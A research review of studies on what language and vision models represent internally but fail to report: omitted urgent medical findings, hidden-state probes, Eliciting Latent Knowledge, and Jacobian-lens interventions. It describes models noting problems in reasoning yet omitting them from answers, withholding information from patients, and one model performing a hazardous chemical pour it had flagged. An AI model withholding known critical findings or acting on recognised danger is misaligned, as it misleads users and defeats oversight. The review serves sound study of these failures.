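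Three stronger models took a shorter version with 24 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported at most 9% of the urgent findings under either narrow instruction. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, reported none. But GPT-5 often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned no answer, leaving only nine usable comparisons for the focused instruction. If it reasoned longest when it noticed the second finding, the missing answers could be the ones that would have mentioned it.

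Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, reporting 83 to 96% of the urgent findings under the narrow instructions. It once introduced one as something it couldn't "ethically ignore". It still reported 96% of them when told that mentioning any other finding would count as a failure.

### How reliable the figures are

Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged whether each answer mentioned the hazard. They agreed closely, and when Shin dropped Haiku's judgements of its own answers, no rate moved by more than five percentage points. Shin spot-checked the judgements but had no independent human raters. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the choice of judge greatly affected how often newer models appeared to answer confidently when they lacked information they needed, but deciding whether an answer mentions a collapsed lung is a simpler task.

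The judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, which is a bigger problem because they could have missed warnings near the end. Shin repeated the focused test three weeks later and had the judges read full answers. The two OpenAI models reported 19 to 20% of the urgent findings, about twice as many as before, though the models might also have changed in the meantime. The gap was still about 0.8, and both models completed the nodule work-up about nine times out of ten.

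The image set has more serious defects. Of Shin's 12 images, two were duplicates, one was an anatomical drawing and one was a photograph of X-ray equipment, leaving eight different X-ray images. On those eight, GPT-4o still reported the star 94% of the time under the open instruction and never while counting ribs. For a fainter object, a translucent disc, the Claude models' gaps between the two instructions were no longer statistically significant.

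The open instruction for the images also contained a hint, the phrase "anything unexpected or artificial". When Shin used it on 11 images with nothing added, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in four, so some of its correct reports may have been guesses. A plain request to describe the image would have been a better comparison.

Results for a star added to an X-ray also may not apply to real disease. In a pilot with unaltered X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open-ended question but left it out when asked to count ribs. But the judges disagreed too often about real findings for Shin to estimate how common such omissions were.

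### Whether the models are only obeying

Shin argues that following instructions is how both people and models come to look for some things and pass over others. People miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes, and in a medical example that Shin cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma. This is Shin's reply to the objection that a model told to discuss only a nodule is following instructions, and that this has nothing to do with blindness.

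The reply is right about the cause, but the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Simons and Chabris asked people afterwards whether they had seen a gorilla, whereas Shin scored the answer to the narrow task. Shin's scoring is like concluding that someone missed the gorilla because they counted 15 passes, when someone who saw it would give the same answer.

Obedience alone could explain the results with the exclusive instruction, since even a radiologist who saw the collapsed lung would leave it out if forbidden to mention it and willing to comply. The focused instruction doesn't forbid anything, and a doctor who asks for a nodule work-up would surely want to hear about a collapsed lung. Report rates with this instruction ranged from 8 to 53% across models, so the omissions depend partly on how each model interprets the request.

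Shin defines the gap by what models report and does not claim that they fail to perceive the hazard, though the word "inattentional" suggests such a failure. The safety concern holds whether or not they perceive it, because a model that sticks closely to a badly chosen question will leave out more of what the user needed to know.

### Separating a failure to register from a decision not to mention

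The most direct follow-up would be a forced choice. After the model has written about the nodule, the tester could ask which of two urgent findings was also in the description. No published study appears to have done this. If the model chose correctly, it must have stored the finding, but this wouldn't show that the finding had any influence while the model was writing about the nodule. Unlike someone who has watched a video once, the model can draw on its stored results for the whole description when it answers the new question.

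*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Shin cites, is the closest published test. It gave six models 654 images with requests that couldn't or shouldn't be carried out as written, for instance because the object was missing. OpenAI's o3 pointed out 31.5% of the problems unprompted, but it was right 83.5% of the time when asked about the problem directly in a separate yes/no question.

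Every image had a problem, so the correct answer was always "no" for missing objects and always "yes" for contradictions. A model that always said "no" would score about 46% overall. One small model scored 43%, with 96% on missing objects and 3% on contradictions. That looks much more like a preference for "no" than hidden knowledge. Such a preference can't explain o3's results, because o3 scored at least 75% on every type of problem.

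Yan and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning before a final answer. GPT-4o identified the problem in 40.9% of its reasoning traces but only 17.7% of its final answers, so it evidently sometimes identified the problem in its reasoning and then left it out of the answer. The four smaller open models showed almost no such difference.

*MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the other related benchmark Shin cites, tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about stories. The models ignored a relevant background detail 9 to 20% of the time, which the researchers call inattentional blindness. The benchmark had no version without the explicit question, so it can't show that the question caused the models to ignore the detail.

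Any forced-choice test also needs trials without a hazard. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), nearly all models reported risks in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had added no hazard. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether a collapsed lung is collapsed may give the same answer about a healthy one.

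A probe could show how far the finding extends to the model's hidden states. If the description comes before the instruction, the hidden states at the description's tokens are the same under both instructions, so any difference must arise later. If the instruction comes first, it can change how the model encodes the description. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could predict from an object's image tokens whether the object was relevant to the task, but only when the task preceded the image.

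When the description comes first, a researcher could try to decode the collapsed lung from the hidden states just before and during the narrow answer. If it is as easy to decode there as under the open instruction, the model probably still represented the finding when it answered but didn't mention it. If it can be decoded only at the positions of the description, the narrow task probably kept the finding from reaching the hidden states at the answer. Shin tested only commercial models, so this experiment would require open ones.

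Related studies give some support to both possibilities. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, found that the question changes which concepts from an image are readable just before the answer, which would fit a hazard that never reaches that position. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied instructions such as not to mention knives. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the forbidden concept remained decodable even when the model avoided the word. At the last position, though, the concept was most decodable in the early layers and less so in later ones. The instruction usually named the concept, which makes it easy to decode, whereas Shin's exclusive instruction never named the hazard.

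In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) used hidden instructions to make a model omit diseases from its answers. They found that descriptions of the model's internal states usually revealed the manipulation, but not necessarily the missing disease.

Models can also leave out information because of who is asking. In *IatroBench* (2026), models answered the same clinical questions from a patient and from a doctor, and they gave the doctor more information. One model gave only the doctor a schedule for coming off a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, so it clearly had the information that it left out of its answer to the patient.

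### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated Shin's experiment on the models released since. The closest test is *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), which includes Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra but measures what models do rather than what they report. Six models received ordinary instructions in scenes with a hidden danger. In one scene, the model was asked to put away samples, but one was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was for chemicals. The models sometimes described what a robot should do and sometimes controlled a simulated robot arm.

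When models did the dangerous thing, they had flagged the danger beforehand in 73% of cases. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 151 of its 152. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would produce chlorine gas, then poured it. But when the models were controlling the robot, they gave no sign of noticing the danger in 32% of unsafe cases. They may have missed it or noticed it without mentioning it.

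These figures depend on visible reasoning, which the GPT models rarely provide. Those models acted unsafely in at most 10% of cases, but they left about a fifth to a quarter of the harmless tasks unfinished. Alt's results therefore can't be used to tell whether newer models would mention a collapsed lung during a nodule work-up.

### A second reader

Shin's remedy is to have another model check the report. GPT-4o mini wrote a focused report on each of 24 scenarios and mentioned none of the urgent findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original description and an instruction to flag any missing critical finding, and it caught the omission in all 24 cases.

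This result is not very surprising, because the second reader had an open task, and the models already reported nearly everything when given one. It also doesn't show what the first model had registered, because the second reader read the original description.

The second reader raised three false alerts on 24 scenarios without an urgent finding. None involved an invented emergency. One was an objection to the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and the other two were about minor omissions. But false alerts would outnumber correct ones where emergencies are rare. If 10 in 1,000 scans had an urgent finding and these rates held, the second reader would catch all 10 and raise about 124 false alerts.

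## Decoding hidden states and comparing them with answers

A model that writes about a lung nodule but leaves out a collapsed lung may still represent the collapse in its hidden states. Researchers with access to those states can train a probe to detect the collapse and compare the probe's accuracy with that of the model's answers. If the probe is more accurate, the model seems to hold information that it doesn't report, though some of the probe's accuracy may come from its own training.

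### Fitting and testing a probe

Most probes are logistic regressions. From a hidden state h, the probe calculates

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that some property is present, such as a statement being true. The probe multiplies each number in h by its own weight, sums the results to get w·h, and adds a constant b. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights and constant that make the correct labels of the training examples most probable, usually with a penalty for large weights. Researchers often fit hundreds of probes, one for each layer and position, and report the best. They should choose the best probe on one set of examples and report its performance on another, because the best of many useless probes will beat chance by luck.

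To compare a probe fairly with the model's answers, testers usually use the AUC, which doesn't depend on a chosen cut-off. It is the probability that a random example with the property gets a higher score than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Testers can calculate the AUC from a probe's scores, or from the model's own score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Laubrock converts the AUC into sensitivity with the formula d′ = √2 × z(AUC). For the small model that answered YES to every logic question, Villuri and colleagues got an AUC of 0.96 from a probe. That corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5, compared with 1.7 from the answer scores.

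A probe can score well merely by memorising its training examples, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure this. To check a part-of-speech probe, for example, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train a second probe to predict those labels. The language model can't have worked out random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Many studies use a simpler check, which is to shuffle the labels among the examples. When Laubrock did this, the probes' average AUC fell to 0.50.

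A probe can also learn a topic instead of the property it is meant to detect. Villuri and colleagues used 30 types of logical argument, each written for 20 subjects. They trained the probe on 29 types, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested all 30. The probe scored at least 0.90 every time, so it hadn't just learned which arguments tend to go with which answer.

Probes may also pick up surface features of the text. Laubrock trained probes to distinguish human from AI texts, along with classifiers that used only counts of words and two-word phrases. On short chat messages, the word counts reached a d′ of 1.73, and the probes a median of 1.35. The hidden states evidently carry the information, but the words alone do too, so this result doesn't show that the model has inferred who wrote the message. Wording explains less of the result on the logic task, where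 a baseline that measured word overlap reached an AUC of only 0.76, and the probe still scored 0.90 when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one.

A probe that passes all these checks may still do part of the computation itself, like the arithmetic probes mentioned earlier. Researchers prefer simple probes because they can compute less on their own. But even a linear probe can add two numbers from the prompt and classify whether their total is over 40, if the hidden state encodes each number along its own direction.

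### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Probes also need labels, which people usually supply. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, described the resulting problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal states may represent the theft even though a person watching the video would see nothing wrong. The Center wanted to train a "reporter", a system that reads those states and reports whether the diamond is still there.

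People can label only the cases they understand, and two different reporters would give the same answers on those cases. One translates what the AI represents about the diamond, and the other works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They disagree only when the video would fool the person, which is when the overseer needs help.

Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose radiologists label 1,000 scans and get 50 wrong. A probe that tracks the disease will agree with 950 labels, while a probe that tracks what a radiologist would conclude will agree with all 1,000. Training therefore favours the probe that repeats the radiologists' mistakes.

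Burns and colleagues (2023) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". It then looks for a probe that minimises

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min[p(yes), p(no)]²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second part keeps the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything. The hope was that truth would be the property that fits this pattern.

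Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that many properties other than truth also fit the formula. For example, a probe could respond to whether the question mentions a banana. If it does, the probe gives the "yes" text a 1 and the "no" text a 0, and if it doesn't, the probe swaps the two values. Both parts of the formula are then zero, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is true. In practice, when they added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt at random, the method tended to find the irrelevant word.

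Most later studies avoid the problem by asking questions whose answers the researchers already know, either from a database or because they produced the texts themselves. This can show that the probe and the model's answer differ on those questions, but the same probe may fail on others. Laubrock used probes trained to distinguish true from false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India." On negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the probes ranked false statements above true ones in two base models (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43). They apparently detected whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only when the statement is not negated.

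### Hidden factual knowledge

Lu, Gao and colleagues made an early version of this comparison with long prompts in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024). They gave models 100 pairs of random codes and asked which code went with a given one. A probe on the hidden state at the last position could identify the relevant pair almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly. They call this "know but don't tell", although the probe found only where the answer was, not the answer itself. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues probed the tokens of models' answers and reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one.

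A probe that predicts errors may only be detecting that a question is hard. Xia and colleagues trained probes to predict which dictionary words a model would fail to produce, and got AUCs between 0.58 and 0.72. Counting how many of the other five models had failed on the same word predicted failures much better, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.93, and required no access to hidden states.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, get around this by comparing different answers to the same question, so that the difficulty of the question drops out. (The lead researcher also led the study of thinking and factual recall described earlier.) They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, score them all, and define

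K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its internal states gives a clearly higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, another language model graded the answers, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. The two main kinds of external score were the probability of generating the answer and P(True), the probability of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe that they had trained on other questions of the same kinds.

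One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, which makes the question harder than it looks. These are one model's scores:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
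| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe had the highest average K for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always P(True), so these models could often identify a correct answer that they were unlikely to generate.

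For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it first once the researchers added it. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. This result is more surprising when there are more different wrong answers. The Volvo question had four, so a random ranking would put the correct answer first a fifth of the time. A question with hundreds of different wrong answers would be much better evidence.

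The size of the gap is also uncertain. The definition requires a comparison with every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only a few. They also trained the probe on labelled answers, while the external scores had no such training. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write free answers, ten features of the visible text can predict correctness at least as well as a probe. Training a classifier on only the text of the same labelled answers would show how much of the 40% gap requires hidden states.

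The probe has at least some practical benefit, since choosing the answer it scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

### When the answer scores hold the same information

Villuri and colleagues argue that much of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the model's scores for the possible answers. Suppose a model's yes-or-no answers are no better than chance. If the gap between its YES and NO scores still ranks the items well, the cut-off between yes and no is in the wrong place. If that gap is uninformative but a probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information that the scores don't reflect. If the probe also fails, the hidden states contain no information that a linear probe can recover.

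Their logic task mostly fits the first description. Between the models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC rose from 0.964 to 0.989 and the answer scores' AUC rose from 0.887 to 0.980, so the probe's advantage shrank from 0.077 to 0.009. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy was lower the further the cut-off was from the middle of the scores (a rank correlation of −0.93). Adding four worked examples to the smallest model's prompt moved its cut-off from 4.6 standard deviations off-centre to almost exactly the centre, and accuracy rose from 50% to 82%.

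They also checked that their method could return a negative result. In another task, an ant moved around a grid and the model had to say whether a stated end point was correct. Each wrong end point was correct for some other path, so the model couldn't judge it without the path. With long paths, the answer scores had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both barely above chance. With short paths, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, so the probe recovered information that was mostly missing from the answer scores.

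The correlation of −0.93 covers only prompts with meaningful labels such as YES and NO. When Villuri and colleagues used arbitrary symbols as labels, some models ranked the conclusions in reverse, and moving a cut-off can't correct that.

### Answers that rank texts in reverse

Laubrock found such reversals with ordinary words as answers. He asked six base models, and the assistants their developers made from them, whether a person or an AI had written each of several hundred German texts. For every text he took the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human", and calculated d′ from these differences. A positive d′ means that AI texts tended to get the higher values. The table gives d′ before and after post-training, with the same prompt:

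| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
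| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

(The last OLMo 3 figure is uncertain, because the model put only about 30% of its probability on the two answers.)

The probes did far better than the answers on all three kinds of text, and many of the answers have a negative d′. As with the commercial models that judged the chat messages, a shifted criterion can't produce this, because it changes every value by the same amount. If a human text has a value of 2 and an AI text a value of 1, subtracting 3 from both gives −1 and −2, so the human text still looks more like AI.

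Many of the models also had an extreme criterion. In 23 of the 36 conditions in the table, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the threshold account describes part of the failure. But on the newspaper articles, centring Qwen3's cut-off would make it wrong more often than right.

Laubrock also checked that criterion and sensitivity can vary separately in these models. He told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were written by AI. This moved the criterion by 1.19 on average, but sensitivity (d′) by only 0.14.

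The reversed answers seem to come from a plausible but mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like. On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models took long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, a rule that didn't fit these messages but may work elsewhere. Laubrock's probes, when trained on newspaper articles, also ranked the chat messages in reverse, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in the Gemma models. A model could therefore get a negative d′ by applying one rule to every kind of text, without representing the right answer and then flipping it.

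### How post-training changes the readout

Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons in the table. The average change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). The average was similar with reworded prompts, but d′ fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons, so the decline is a tendency that may not hold for a particular model.

With the negated statements about cities, post-training had the opposite effect. Probes trained on these statements separated true from false perfectly in every base model, which gives a d′ of 4.54, the highest value the measure allows with 748 pairs. The answers were another matter:

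| Model | d′ of answers, base model | d′ of answers after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

(The Gemma base models rarely gave either of the two expected answers, so their figures are less reliable.)

To explain why the same training harmed one judgment and repaired another, Laubrock searched the post-training data of two of the models. Both sets contained thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but he found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This suggests that post-training improves a readout when the data include suitable examples, though two data sets are too few to establish this.

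He therefore trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts correctly labeled as human or AI. For comparison, he trained other copies on the same texts with random labels. The correct labels raised d′ on the newspaper articles to 2.18, against −0.06 with random labels, and on the textbook summaries to 1.39, against 0.03. On the chat messages, d′ fell to −0.58, against −0.21. Probes could still identify whether a human or an AI wrote the chat messages about as well as before, so the model still had the information but had learned to misinterpret it.

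One further test bears on whether the model uses what a probe finds. Laubrock fitted a probe to news texts in the base model, before any of this training, and applied it to the 300 chat messages. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. A classifier that counted words in the same news texts managed only 0.32 with the correctly trained models. The trained models' answers thus followed features that the base model already represented, beyond what the words alone predict. A correlation can't prove use, but this is more than most probe studies offer. (Laubrock also exchanged hidden states between versions of a model, which is a more direct test.)

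The experiment shows that a small amount of training data can set the direction of a readout. It leaves open what caused the decline in the released models, because training on the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce it.

### Probes on vision-language models

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-NEXT, an open vision-language model, to name the breed of dog in photographs. The model identified the breed correctly 31.0% of the time, while a probe on its vision encoder did so 90.4% of the time. They conclude that the encoder captures the breed but the language model fails to express it.

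The probe, however, got the breed names from its training labels. It can succeed as long as the encoder represents beagles and spaniels differently, even if nothing in the model connects that difference with the word "beagle". Chandhok and colleagues blame a poor link between the encoder and the language model, and note that only 0.17% of the examples in one LLaVA training set concern dog breeds. On this account, the model can tell the breeds apart and may well know their names, but the probe's success is weak evidence that the model represents a particular dog as a beagle.

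Probes can also be less accurate than the model's answers. When asked whether one object was above, below or beside another, the model was right more often than probes on the encoder, which did poorly. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the encoder, but they averaged its output over the whole image before probing, which probably discards much of the information about where objects are.

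Counting avoids the problem with names, since any model can write "3". *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich edited to have three. A 3-billion-parameter model counted correctly in 138 of the 197 ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. When it gave the usual number for an edited picture, a probe at some middle layer gave the true number a probability above 50% in about half of the cases. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 62.5%.

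These probes were small neural networks, which can do more computation of their own than linear probes, and the true number only had to pass 50% at one of many layers. It would help to know how often a number that was neither the true one nor the usual one passed the same test. Zhou and colleagues do check whether the answers follow the probe, by comparing the change in the probe's reading with the change in the model's answer scores for each pair of pictures. In the smaller model, the two changes were only weakly related in layers 12 to 23 and strongly related from layer 24 on. The middle layers therefore contained a count that a probe could find but that had little to do with the answer.

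In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of five shapes joined by arrows. The model named an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time. It did little better than the 50% expected from guessing on an arrow's direction (53.9%) and on whether a path led from one shape to another (55.9%), although probes found signals for both.

Yoshida and colleagues' first probes relied on a shortcut. A probe for the colour of shape A could score almost perfectly at some positions by outputting whatever colour was there, regardless of whether the shape was A. The researchers solved this by adding diagrams that lacked the shape or arrow in question and requiring the probe to indicate that it was missing.

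However, they set a low bar for success. They counted a signal as decodable if a probe beat chance, and for each layer they reported the best position in the image. Suppose probes at 300 positions can detect an arrow but do no better than chance on its direction. On 200 diagrams, each will score about 50%, give or take 3.5 points, and if their errors are independent, the best will score about 60% by chance. They also described their evidence for paths as weak.

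The answers may also have had a criterion problem. On flowcharts, the model scored 50.0% on both questions, as it would by always giving the same answer. Yoshida and colleagues marked the text of the answers, so their results can't show whether the scores behind the answers still ranked the diagrams correctly. They also couldn't test whether the model uses the two signals, because damaging the hidden states can't lower accuracy that is already at chance.

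Some probes succeed because the property they test for is very easy to detect. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine models questions about pictures but replaced each picture with a plain black image. Probes could distinguish the black image from a real one with at least 99% accuracy in every model, and in eight of them from the first layer on. The models still made up answers in 1.1% to 99.4% of cases. The probes show that the models registered the missing picture, so failing to detect it doesn't explain the made-up answers. Hong and Quan point out that this result doesn't show whether the models encode the answer when there is a picture.

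The study counts a response as "visual sycophancy" if the black image makes the model more likely to produce statements such as "The image is completely black" and clearly changes its output probabilities, but the model answers the question anyway. This happened in 28.1% of cases. An earlier version of the study reported 75.9% because it tested whether the model's own response was more probable than a fixed refusal. A model's own response nearly always is, even when it is a refusal in other words. The earlier version therefore classed 98.9% of Qwen3-VL-32B's responses as sycophantic, although that model almost always said it couldn't see anything.

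When a model seems to ignore a picture, the vision encoder itself may carry less information. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that the question was about. On 83 items where this hardly changed one model's output, probes on the encoders of six models distinguished the blurred picture from the original 72 to 79% of the time. On items where the blur changed the output, the probes did so 86 to 91% of the time.

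Zhang instead emphasises that the models' top answer changed only 2 to 11% of the time on the 83 items, at least 65 percentage points below the probes' accuracy. But a probe that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time and would still show a gap of about 40 points. The probes also detect blur rather than the answer, and a model that can still make out a blurred dog is right to keep answering "dog". The probes' lower accuracy on the 83 items suggests that the blur had removed less from the encoder's representation, which would partly explain why the answers stayed the same.

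## Changing hidden states to find which ones drive reports

A probe can find a colour or a count that has no influence on the model's answer. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the hidden states and see whether the report changes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic did this on a large scale in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), running most of the experiments on Anthropic's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that a small part of what a model represents about a concept controls what it can report, and that the model also uses a lot of information that never enters this part.

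### Global workspace theory

The idea came from global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. It holds that the brain contains many specialised systems, such as those for vision and movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can read. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. The workspace has little room, so information must compete for entry. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use this limit to explain why people busy with another task fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

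A model with something similar would have a small set of representations that it can report and that many of its internal processes can use. Gurnee and colleagues began with the first property. They looked for the directions in hidden states that make a model likely to produce particular words, and then tested whether the model also reasons with them. (The theory concerns what Block calls access consciousness. They take no position on whether models experience anything.)

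### The Jacobian lens

Their tool starts with a hidden state h at one layer and one position. Adding a small vector δ to h changes the later layers, and so alters the final-layer hidden state at that position and at every position after it. If δ is small enough, the effect is close to proportional: doubling δ doubles it. A matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes the relationship:

change in final hidden state ≈ (∂h_final / ∂h) × δ

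The Jacobian is different for every prompt. Strengthening "spider" might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and less likely in a story about a web. To find what a change does in general, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over 1,000 passages of text, over the positions in each passage, and over all the later positions that each one can affect. Effects that depend on one context tend to cancel out, as in this made-up example:

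| Effect of the same small change | Score for "spider" | Score for "eight" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage 1 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Passage 2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Passage 3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Average | +0.3 | about 0 |

Calling the averaged matrix J, the last step is to apply the fixed matrix W that the model itself uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for every token:

scores = W × norm(J × h)

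Here norm is a rescaling that the model also applies. The highest-scoring words are those the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, in typical contexts.

Each word also has its own direction, v = Jᵀw, where w is the word's row in W. Apart from the rescaling, the word's score is the dot product v·h. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that v is also the direction in which a small change to h raises the word's score fastest, on average over contexts. Researchers can therefore use the same vector to detect a concept and to insert it.

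An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly to the hidden state. This assumes that every layer represents a word in the same direction as the last layer, which is roughly right near the end of the model but not earlier. On one question with the answer "red" and the unspoken middle step "Mars", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave only meaningless fragments before 58% of the way through the model. A third method, the tuned lens, uses a map trained to predict the model's final output. It showed "red" from 38% of the way through and did not show "Mars".

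Unlike a probe, the Jacobian lens needs no labelled examples, so it can't repeat labelling mistakes, but it can only find concepts that have a word.

### Which part of a concept drives the report

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. They measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions each hidden state contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. A hidden state with 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby" would end up with 0.5 of "Soccer" and 3 of "Rugby". The model then answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word from outside the model's top ten outputs into its top five 88% of the time.

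But a model may represent soccer in several ways, and other directions might have worked just as well. To get a fuller representation of each concept, the researchers recorded the hidden state just before the model answered a request to talk about that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then looked for the combination of 16 word directions, with positive weights, that best approximated the result. (Without a limit on the number, word directions could reproduce almost any vector, because there are more words than dimensions.) This combination is the verbalizable part of the representation, and the remainder is the non-verbalizable part.

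The verbalizable part typically had 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it moved the new word into the top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. The researchers scaled both parts to the same length, although the verbalizable part is naturally about a quarter as long as the other. The comparison therefore measures how effective each part is at a given length more than how much each contributes in ordinary use.

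The remaining 5% has two possible explanations. The non-verbalizable part might affect the answer directly, or later layers might use it to recompute the concept in verbalizable form. To test which was true, the researchers repeated the swap while holding the relevant word directions, at every layer and position, at their values from an undisturbed run. Swapping the non-verbalizable part then had no effect, which suggests that it had influenced the report only through the verbalizable part.

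However, the clamp itself partly guarantees this result. Near the last layer, the direction for "Rugby" is almost the same as the row of W that gives "Rugby" its score, so holding that direction fixed there would keep the model from answering "Rugby" no matter how it computed the answer. The clamp is a better control when the clamped word is not the answer.

### Swapping a step in the model's reasoning

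Two-step questions meet this condition. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider and then that spiders have eight legs. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the hidden states, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the new answer ranked first after the swap 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

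They also split fuller representations of the middle step into a verbalizable part and the rest, using 90 questions. Swapping the verbalizable part changed the answer on 61% of trials, and swapping the rest changed it on 28%. When they held the verbalizable part fixed, swapping the rest changed the answer on only 6% of trials. The answer itself was still free to change, so the drop is fairly strong evidence that most of this reasoning goes through the verbalizable part.

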